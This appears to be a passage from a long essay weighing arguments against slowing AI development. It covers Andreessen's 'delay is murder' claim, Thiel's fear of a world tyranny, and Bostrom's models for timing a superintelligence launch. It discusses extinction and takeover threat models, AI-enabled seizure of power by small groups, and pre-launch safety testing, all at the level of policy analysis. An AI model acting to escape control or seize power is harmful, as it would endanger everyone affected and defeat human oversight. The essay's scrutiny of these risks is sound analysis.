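Andreessen explains the demand for regulation with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. Baptists wanted America to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining society, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they expected to make money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that will protect them from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers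 usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a curb on banks that were "too big to fail", and he says those banks are now much larger.

The theory helps to predict who will lobby for a rule and how they may bend it to their advantage. It is little help in judging whether the danger is real, and Andreessen grants that bootleggers can exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". He promises to judge the arguments on their merits, but when he replies to the extinction argument he soon returns to motives, calling AI risk a cult and saying that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

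Andreessen can also be suspected of self-interest. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and he ends the essay by promising to back as many of their engineers as it can. Disconnect, a technology blog, noted that the firm had also been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that boom collapsed. None of this shows that he is wrong, just as a safety researcher's salary doesn't show that the researcher is wrong.

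Events in 2026 were harder for the theory to explain. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves moved to slow it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the major labs.

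Whether they are bootleggers depends on the rule they get. An expensive licence for every developer would keep newcomers out and benefit the leaders. A cap on only the most powerful systems would bind the leaders first and give smaller firms time to catch up. The kind of rule a lab supports is therefore evidence of whether it is acting from self-interest.

Karpf (2026) says in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the insiders who raise the alarm believe it and are not just marketing their products, but that their belief is no reason for the rest of us to believe them. That seems right, but it doesn't help answer Andreessen's question about extinction.

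### Growth and its enemies

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argues more broadly that everything good comes from growth and that "societies, like sharks, grow or die." He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth forever. He says that without growth, people fight over what exists, and society decays, collapses and dies. He thinks the Earth could hold 50 billion people or more if growth continues, and that their descendants could settle other planets.

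This comes close to the fear of curtailed potential, but he does not say how long a halt would have to last. He also moves too quickly from growth to AI. The growth he celebrates began in the eighteenth century and continued for more than two hundred years with almost no help from AI, so pausing one kind of AI would not halt the economy. He quotes the economist Paul Collier's remark that lack of growth is "a kill-all", but Collier was writing about the world's poorest countries, where stagnation does kill people. A rich country that limited superintelligence and kept inventing other things would be in a very different position.

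A defender could answer that rich countries have ageing populations and slow growth, and that AI is the only technology powerful enough to rescue them. That might be true, but Andreessen doesn't estimate what would happen to them without it.

Andreessen makes a good point about who gains from invention. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and the rest goes to everyone else. A rule that costs a company one dollar in profit might therefore cost the public fifty. But companies also don't bear all the losses from disasters they cause, since a firm that caused a global catastrophe could lose no more than it was worth. Markets may well reward useful inventions too little and also do too little to deter the most dangerous ones.

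The manifesto is best known for its list of enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names it has used, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignores or belittles evidence of harm done by technologies. Andreessen calls his philosophy material rather than political and denies being a utopian, but Meyer's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023) disputed both claims.

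Andreessen criticizes the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a new activity until someone shows it is safe. He says it would have prevented nearly all progress since fire, and cites nuclear power as proof. He is right about the strictest form of the rule, because nobody can prove in advance that an invention is safe, and doing without it can be dangerous too. But a person can reject the rule and still support a pause. The four-number test in the first section puts no burden of proof on either side and only compares how much each course would lose. Andreessen's warning that stagnation ends in death belongs in that comparison too, because it is a claim about existential risk, though he dislikes the term.

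### "A form of murder"

Andreessen believes that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that any deceleration "will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that could have saved them from existing is "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* took him to mean impeding AI in any way. A friendlier interviewer, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, thought that the manifesto mainly promotes a substantive optimism about technology and growth. On that reading, the murder claim may be an exaggeration meant to wake people up.

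Taken literally, the charge that delay kills requires three things to be true: AI would have saved the people who died, restraint stopped it from doing so, and stopping a rescue is as bad as killing.

Nobody knows how many people AI would save, or how soon. Andreessen has become more careful about how fast change will come. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises his view that both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy. In *Beyond P(doom)*, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) discussed barriers to progress, which Andreessen thinks are often institutional, such as regulation and policy.

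It is tempting to conclude that a short pause costs almost nothing, since a cure would take years to reach patients anyway. That is a mistake. Let D be the number of deaths in the world each year, f the share that AI would eventually prevent, and d the length of the delay in years. If the delay pushes the whole process back, from discovery to the last clinic, and the death rate stays constant, the number of extra deaths is

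f × D × d

however slowly the cures spread. D is about 62 million. If AI eventually prevented a fifth of deaths, a six-month delay would cost 0.2 × 62 million × 0.5, or about 6 million lives. A slow rollout only moves those deaths to later years.

An AI pause causes fewer deaths if something else determines when treatments become available. If a medicine needs a factory that will not open until 2035, discovering it in 2030 instead of 2029 makes no difference to when patients get it. So the more Andreessen blames institutions for slow progress, the fewer deaths he can blame on an AI pause rather than on those institutions.

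The charge that delay kills also requires that the restraint be what blocked the life-saving technology. A limit on the largest general-purpose systems need not affect self-driving software. One reader of a pro-acceleration essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slowing down large language models. The essay's author replied that general-purpose agents able to do human jobs would matter much more for health, because medicine depends on the whole economy. More money for medical research in 1925, the author argued, would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed an industry that could liquefy helium in bulk. On this view, the features that make agents useful also make them dangerous, so a pause would delay the cures along with the hazard that motivated it.

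The moral step from delaying AI to killing people is stronger than it may look. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has done more than fail to help, and many people would call that killing. This weakens the defense regulators might offer, that they only let people die, which most of us consider less bad than killing.

If a man holds a lifeguard back because he has good reason to think the rescue rope is electrified and will kill everyone in the water, few people would call him a murderer, even if he turned out to be wrong. We would ask how good his reason was. For AI, that means asking how likely it is to kill everyone, and Andreessen can't answer that by calling delay murder.

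The charge of murder also applies to people who speed up AI development. If a policy that leads to deaths is a form of murder, so is exposing everyone to a deadly risk without their consent. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing all of them means 83 million expected deaths. Andreessen would answer that the chance is practically zero. If so, delay has no safety benefit and he is right to oppose it, but his argument then depends on the risk being low rather than on the claim that delay is murder.

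### Six months of deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months, which is 0.4% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. A six-month pause would still save more living people than would die because of it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Longer delays need larger cuts. The table gives the break-even cut for each delay, assuming that deaths continue at today's rate.

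| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Break-even cut if AI would prevent all of them | Break-even cut if AI would prevent a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 31 million | 0.4 points | 0.07 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Thirty years | 1.9 billion | 22 points | 4.5 points |

Andreessen's murder charge is a weak objection to a short pause that makes AI even slightly safer, but a serious one to a thirty-year wait. People who want to wait that long should have to explain why it would remove enough risk to justify the delay.

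The sum leaves out several things, some of which favour caution and some speed.

- It counts deaths and ignores how many years each person loses. Most people who die in a given month are old, and a cure for one disease might give them only a few more years, while extinction would also kill children. But if AI could stop ageing, the old would lose as much as the young.
- It ignores everyone not yet born. On an impersonal view their loss would outweigh all the other numbers here.
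- It ignores benefits other than survival, such as less pain and poverty.
- It assumes that the pause ends. If it has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and AI would have saved everyone, that chance costs about another percentage point, so a six-month pause must cut the risk by about 1.4 points.
- It ignores what rivals do during the pause, and any war or pandemic that AI might have prevented.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 models of when to launch superintelligence deal with several of these complications.

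Above all, the sum does not measure how much a pause would reduce the risk. A six-month pause would not reduce it at all if researchers did nothing useful in that time, but might reduce it by much more than 0.4 points if they found a serious fault in a system about to go on sale.

### When only the near future counts

The forum author who made the point about MRI scanners argues for speed more carefully than Andreessen does. The argument starts from the view, mentioned in the first section, that people can reliably predict only short-term effects. Nobody accepts a disastrous war today because someone calculates that it will bring great benefits in a billion years, and experts cannot even agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years. The harm from delaying AI, by contrast, will come in the near future, because people will die who would have been saved by faster medical progress.

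The author counts extinction as the death of the eight billion people now alive, whereas Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* treated it as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. The author says an asteroid might cause that, but an AI system that killed us would still exist and could build its own civilisation. On this account, human extinction would be a terrible "catastrophe of replacement", but it would not leave the stars unused.

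Counted that way, extinction and delay can be compared directly. The author judges that delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but that a decade's delay to cut the risk by one point would not. The table supports both judgements, although the author's figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade is high. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die.

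The most direct reply is that extinction by AI would also be a near-term effect. If it happened in 2035, it would come no later than the cures. We have never seen an AI system kill everyone or cure ageing. People will almost certainly die during a delay, but the claim that AI would have saved them is a forecast. The forecasts of extinction and of cures are linked, as the author points out, because any system powerful enough to wipe us out could also do enormous good. That is a reason to take both seriously, but not to treat the benefit as certain.

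It is less clear that the long-run effects of extinction are unpredictable. The effects of most choices may fade over a million years, but extinction is permanent. The author replies that if AI is going to take over the world eventually, a delay may only postpone the change, so anyone who appeals to the far future must show that waiting would bring a lasting improvement. Some people answer that machines without consciousness would leave nobody to enjoy the future, which Bostrom has compared to "a Disneyland without children". The author thinks that sophisticated enough machines would be conscious too. Even if they were, we might still care what they wanted, and a few years of work on the aims of AI systems could matter for as long as those systems lasted.

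The most important disagreement for policy is about evidence. The author thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a pause would not make it much less likely. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. The author adds that AI models have likewise become better at doing what users want. This describes most technologies well, but it has the same weakness as Verdon's faith in markets, because nobody would be left to fix a mistake that killed everyone. Another reader asked how fast progress ought to be, since people need time to adapt.

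This argument does not depend on delay curtailing humanity's potential. Someone who accepts it should judge each proposed delay by its length and by how much safety it would add, and may well conclude that a long pause would be a terrible mistake, though not an existential catastrophe.

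## Peter Thiel and the fear that caution leads to a world state

The investor Peter Thiel, unlike Andreessen, accepts that technology could destroy the world. He still thinks caution is the greater danger, because he expects frightened people to accept a world government that would end freedom and progress. Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for defence and intelligence agencies, and was the first outside investor in Facebook.

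He set out the argument in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024 and returned to it with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025. That autumn he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, and recordings soon reached the newspapers. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) relays the Washington Post's report that he warned that limits on technology could destroy the United States and bring totalitarian rule everywhere. He then wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for First Things, an American religious journal. In March 2026 he took the lectures to Rome, where Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous", according to Bove's *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (2026).

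### Antichrist or Armageddon

In Christian prophecy the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before Christ returns. Armageddon is the last great battle, and people now use the word for any end of the world. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife had considered such language a relic until it resurfaced in Silicon Valley.

Thiel uses fear of the end of the world to explain how one ruler could take it over. He admires two stories from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming superman wins the whole world. He told Hoover that both have the same plot hole, because the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches and everyone submits. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing explanation. Once people could imagine the end of the world, someone could gain power by promising to prevent it. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel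 the Antichrist?* quotes him telling Douthat that the Antichrist would "talk about Armageddon nonstop". The Antichrist would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. Paul does not mention the Antichrist in that verse, and critics dispute Thiel's reading of it.

*Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay by Thiel and Wolfe in First Things, illustrates the idea with the comic *Watchmen*. A billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of people in New York, and America and the Soviet Union set up a world government to protect the planet. The essay also discusses the 1946 film *One World or None*, which told viewers to choose between worldwide control of atomic energy and death. Thiel dislikes that framing because nobody would choose "none". He says "Antichrist or Armageddon" at least makes both options sound bad, so people will look for a third.

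In the lectures he applied the idea to living people. Gizmodo quotes him describing today's Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that Thiel regards such people as "legionnaires" who mean no harm but help build the institutions a tyrant would need.

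Yudkowsky replied that authorities in several Christian denominations reject this theology. The argument works without it, though, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. Without the Bible, Thiel's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Technology outside computing has stagnated since about 1970, mostly because people became afraid of it.
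2. As technologies grow more dangerous, frightened people will give up more and more in return for safety.
3. No country can protect itself from what another country builds, so only a global authority could deliver that safety.
4. A global authority would have no rivals, and nobody could escape it, so nothing would limit its power.
5. It would hold technology back, and people in a society that does not grow fight over what there is, which would make the government harsher still.

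Thiel therefore fears a lasting tyranny that also stagnates. He and Wolfe see an example in the Japanese comic *One Piece*, whose World Government has ruled for eight hundred years and suppresses an old technology much like our own. Ord would count such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

Thiel told Hoover that "the technologies are dangerous", but that in some sense "it's even more dangerous not to do them". In First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he and Wolfe name AI among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear. So his argument, unlike Verdon's and Andreessen's, does not require the risk from AI to be close to zero.

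His reason for ranking tyranny first is much weaker. He told Hoover that we should worry about both dangers, but "way more" about the Antichrist "because no one's worried about it". An extra hour spent on a neglected danger may do a lot of good, but neglect doesn't make the danger likely, and people ignore many dangers because they are improbable.

### The evidence for stagnation

According to Cannon's summary in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025), Thiel told Douthat that only digital technologies such as blockchain and AI have made substantial progress for decades, because since the 1970s anxiety about growth has made people averse to risk and raised regulatory barriers.

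There is good evidence of a slowdown, at least in America. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon measured total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. It grew by about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Productivity doubles in 37 years at the first rate and in more than a century at the second. Airliners also fly no faster than they did in 1970.

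But "stagnated" is too strong. Solar panels cost less than a hundredth of what they did in the mid-1970s, American life expectancy has risen from about 71 to about 79, and biologists have learned to read and edit genes. Leaving out computing also understates the progress, since much of the progress in medicine and engineering relied on computers.

It is harder to show that fear caused the slowdown. Gordon thinks the greatest inventions, such as electric light and running water, could happen only once. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Few safety rules constrained chip designers, so it seems progress simply gets harder as a field matures. Thiel's explanation fits nuclear power better, because public fear and strict regulation did hold it back.

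Even if Thiel is right about the cause, the same history counts against his later steps, because people slowed those technologies through national laws and public opinion, without a world government. Slower growth also did not make rich countries tyrannical, and Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies in the 1970s. Thiel could answer that growth only slowed, so nobody has seen how a modern society behaves when growth stops altogether.

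### Whether caution needs a world government

Thiel bases the third step on the stronger global government that Bostrom proposed with his vulnerable world hypothesis. Thiel told Hoover that to stop everyone from programming AI, someone would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account by Lonsdale, another founder of Palantir, quotes Thiel calling one-world governance the "default political solution".

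Others who oppose a ban make a similar point without the theology. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was speaking on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, in response to Dan Hendrycks, who had called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs.

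This is a serious objection to a ban on all AI research everywhere, but most caution is much milder. A country can make developers liable for the harm they cause, or require them to test their systems, without other countries' agreement. Countries can also cooperate without merging. Lichtenberg lists the Paris Agreement on climate change among the institutions that Thiel's theory makes suspect, but under that agreement each country sets its own target, and the United States has left it twice. Thiel's greatest fear about a world state is that "there would be no outside left", but countries can remain outside an agreement that they are free to leave.

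Thiel's defenders can reply that mild measures will not satisfy frightened people. If one country slows down and others don't, the danger remains, so the same people will ask for a treaty and then for someone to police it. Verdon's worry about centralised power is similar. This reply works best against people who believe that any superintelligence, built anywhere, would kill everyone. Rules in one country cannot satisfy them, but could satisfy people who think the risk is moderate and that more careful companies would lower it.

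The four-number test from the first section can compare a worldwide ban with national rules. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that going ahead keeps 90% of the future's value. A worldwide ban might cut the risk to 5% but have a 6% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny, so it would keep 0.94 × 0.95, or about 89.3%. National rules might cut the risk only to 9%, with a 0.2% chance of such a tyranny, so they would keep 0.998 × 0.91, or about 90.8%. The ban would then be worse than doing nothing, and the national rules would be better. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can share Thiel's fear, oppose a ban because of it and still support regulation.

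The sum treats a tyranny as worth nothing, like extinction, but a cruel enough tyranny could be worse than extinction. If it were as bad as a good future is good, a 6% chance of it would be as bad as a 12% chance of extinction. This is probably the best reason to take Thiel's worry seriously, even for someone who thinks a world state is very unlikely.

History suggests that a world state is unlikely. After 1945 people had an excellent reason to be afraid, and influential figures called for a world government. Thiel and Wolfe quote J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, agreeing that there could be no permanent peace without one. Eighty years later there is still none. Thiel and Wolfe say that the Cold War interrupted the project, and Thiel credits anti-communism with holding back a communist world state. But America and China are rivals now, so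 the same obstacle remains. America had no equal after the Cold War, but its attempt to build a rules-based international order still did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, as First Things' *The Pope and President Tangle* points out.

That article also mentions that Pope Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority". This is awkward for Thiel and Wolfe, who present Benedict as their main source on the Antichrist.

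Thiel does not reject every international agreement. He told Hoover that countries should perhaps have trade treaties, provided that people who don't believe in free trade negotiate them, because they will look hardest at the details. The same advice would suit a treaty on AI, because negotiators who feared a world government would insist on a right to leave and an expiry date.

### Whether the tyranny would last

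The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* quotes the lectures at length. In them, Thiel says the Antichrist's reign, or his rise to power, lasts three and a half years. Christians expect God to end his reign. Anyone making the argument without the religion has to explain why the tyranny would be permanent, because a short one would not be an existential catastrophe.

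Thiel fears a world state because there would be no other countries outside it. He compares it to an East Germany that nobody could leave. This is a fair point, since East Germans could see on West German television that life was better elsewhere, and the regime collapsed soon after they found a way out. People under a world state would have nowhere else to compare it with and no foreign power to help them rebel.

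But empires also break up from within, when a ruler dies or the generals quarrel. To prevent that for centuries, a government would have to watch everybody and have police who never refused an order. Advanced AI would help with both more than any other technology. So a world state that gave up advanced AI would lose its best means of lasting forever. If it kept AI for itself and banned it for everyone else, the danger would come from AI as well as from caution. Thiel also doubts that a world state would make people safe. In the Bible, the Antichrist comes before Armageddon, and Thiel told Hoover that under a world government the AI might still go "mad".

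### Tyranny without caution

Building AI quickly could also produce a tyrant. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Machines that did all of those people's jobs would remove that limit. For this reason, Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued in 2025 that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in a democracy.

*At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly in September 2026 of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals. Thiel would probably hear this as another call for peace and safety. But if Guterres is right, those companies became powerful by growing quickly, and caution had little to do with it.

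Thiel's career supports the objection. In the lectures he complained that governments have spent 25 years building a "machinery" of tax treaties and financial surveillance, and he said that companies such as PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted". Governments built that machinery without a pause in AI, and Thiel, as a founder of Palantir, knows that technology companies sell them some of the tools.

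Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his investments. Without calling the theology insincere, he objects that it closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule in good faith with someone who regards its supporters as servants of the Antichrist. This objection applies only to the religious version of the argument, since people can debate the five steps above in the ordinary way. Lonsdale defends the old religious stories as models for thinking about new problems.

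A defender could also argue that a company or country that used AI to oppress people would still have rivals, unlike a world government. Competition does limit power as long as nobody gets too far ahead. But a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to disable its rivals' systems, and then it would have no effective rivals either. Thiel partly recognizes this, since he called the United States "a natural candidate for both" the Antichrist and the power that holds the Antichrist back.

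Anyone who fears a world tyranny has to compare two ways it could arise. Nearly two hundred governments might give up their power out of fear, or the winner of an AI race might take it from them. Thiel describes only the first in any detail. The second seems at least as likely. A slowdown could make it less likely by giving rivals time to catch up, unless it binds only the most careful competitors.

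## A philosopher's calculation of how long to wait

Nick Bostrom, whose proposal for a stronger global government alarms Thiel, has also made a rigorous case against waiting too long for AI. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) persuaded many people to fear the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated when people alive today should want it to arrive. In many of the cases he tried, the best date was at most a few years after the technology became available, even when it had a substantial chance of killing everyone. The popular economics blog Marginal Revolution brought the abstract to more readers that February in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

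The paper is partly a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, because everyone now alive will eventually die. Those deaths would not be an existential catastrophe, but he counts only the interests of people who exist now and leaves future generations to later work. His calculation therefore gives much more support to Andreessen's charge that delay kills than to the claim that delay endangers humanity's future.

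### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics of rapid AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but nobody has a safe option with AI. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient faces a small risk of death each day without surgery, and those risks add up. The operation could be fatal, but it could give the patient many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

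His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world is younger than about 31. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and violence, and at that rate the average person would live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

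(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97.1%.

So a person who cared only about expected years of life would accept a risk of extinction of up to 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Like Verdon's argument, this model includes only two options, "now" and "never". The 97% is the risk that a selfish person should accept to avoid giving up the technology forever. It doesn't apply to a ten-year delay. A patient who would accept a terrible surgeon over no surgeon may still prefer to wait for a good one. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting.

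### How long to wait

Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m1 the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let p0 be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and g the fraction of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year. The model uses the continuous version of that rate, r = −ln(1 − g). If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for

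E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) / m1

more years. The first part is the time lived while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

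Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105, and the bracket comes to 5.37 × p0.

| Risk if launched today | Value of the bracket | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27 | None |
| 20% | 1.07 | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.68 | 9.4 years |

The bracket equals 1 when the risk is 18.6%, so under the formula people should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch by about two percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 81% chance of working. That is also a loss of about two points, and waiting beyond that point loses more than it gains.

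The acceptable risk depends on how fast research makes AI safer. If research halves the risk every year, people should wait until it is about 3%. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, they should launch at 69%, for the same reason that a patient in the surgery comparison gains little by waiting when surgeons are barely improving. The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 14.3 years. A reader who reran the model reported in the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this was a typing error for 31.4 years, and the formula confirms the correction.

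### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds several complications. The table shows the best delay when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
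| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the delays do not change very much, but the highest risk they should accept to avoid never having superintelligence falls from 97% to 44%. This is because 1,400 more years are then worth only about 33 years today, and 40 more years are worth about 18.

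A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. In the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom shows that, with these figures, a person should still wait if the risk is above 34%, even if the future would be infinitely good. A better future makes it more important to be alive for the launch and for the launch to succeed, and research is improving the odds of both happening faster than death is reducing them. This is a good reply to Verdon and Andreessen, who often argue from the size of what AI could give us.

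The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He uses a standard formula that makes the value of a life of x years proportional to x^(1 − γ), so extra years add less when γ is higher. His main value for γ, 0.26, comes from health economics research on ordinary lifespans, and it may not apply well to 1,400 years. Suppose a healthy person with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between 1,400 years and immediate death. Without discounting, refusing implies a γ above 0.8, about three times Bostrom's figure. Many people would probably refuse, and for them the acceptable risk is much lower than in his tables.

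People of different ages should also want different launch dates. By the basic formula, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of 54%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it is 13%. If the risk today is 50%, the first would launch immediately and the second would wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that policies often give extra weight to the worst off, who include the old, the sick and the poor, and that this would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the opposing view, that a person who has reached seventy has already had a full life, because old age seems unattractive mainly when it comes with illness and loneliness, which he expects superintelligence to cure or relieve.

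### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that AGI is ready now. Bostrom's more realistic version has two periods, one before anybody can build AGI and one after. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, they can test AGI itself and use it in their research, so he expects a burst of progress that fades as they solve the easier problems.

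In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, research removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The first 1.3 years of a pause would therefore cut the risk almost in half. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk would fall to about 30% by the time AGI arrives and to about 15% after a 1.3-year pause. Waiting longer would not be worthwhile because progress would then slow to 10% a year.

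Bostrom also asks what happens if people can choose how quickly AGI arrives. In the same scenario, but with a 20% risk today, the best plan is to skip the five years and build AGI at once, then pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The plan has two halves, rushing to AGI and then pausing before launch, and doing only the first can be worse than doing neither. If the risk today is 50%, rushing and then pausing for 1.3 years gives a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, before any discounting. Without the pause, rushing gives 700 years, while letting AGI arrive five years later gives about 875. So anyone who quotes Bostrom in favour of speed should also explain who will pause at the end, and why they will be able to. Bostrom admits that this is difficult. He likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to work on safety,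 because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads last only a few months. He also suggests that America and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

Safety tests change the plan from a fixed date to a policy that depends on the results. In Bostrom's model, the first AGI's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk. A system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a system is the safer of the two by almost five. The tests do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a pass raises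 the odds of the lower risk by only an eighth.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the scenario above, it lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where AGI is available immediately, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow people to stop waiting. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

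He also warns that his models do not support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose a date. He lists many ways a pause could backfire or become permanent.

### Consent and the killing of 97%

The angriest response was *Full speed ahead!* by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says Bostrom shaped much of his thinking on AI. He was shocked that a leading theorist of existential risk had come out mostly in favour of hurrying. He points out that under some assumptions, launching immediately is the best choice in Bostrom's model even at a 95% risk. This is true when research is making no progress. If research halves the risk each year, the best choice from the same starting risk is to wait almost five years.

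Häggström's strongest objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks Bostrom's silence on this suggests an elitist attitude. The surgery comparison supports Häggström, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a launch would affect eight billion people, including healthy young ones who would rather wait.

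Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the forum thread by saying that a patient makes the final decision but can still want an analysis of the trade-offs, and that people can study the effects of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether a company that had done it could act on it alone. Bostrom himself expects the process that decides the outcome will probably not be fully legitimate.

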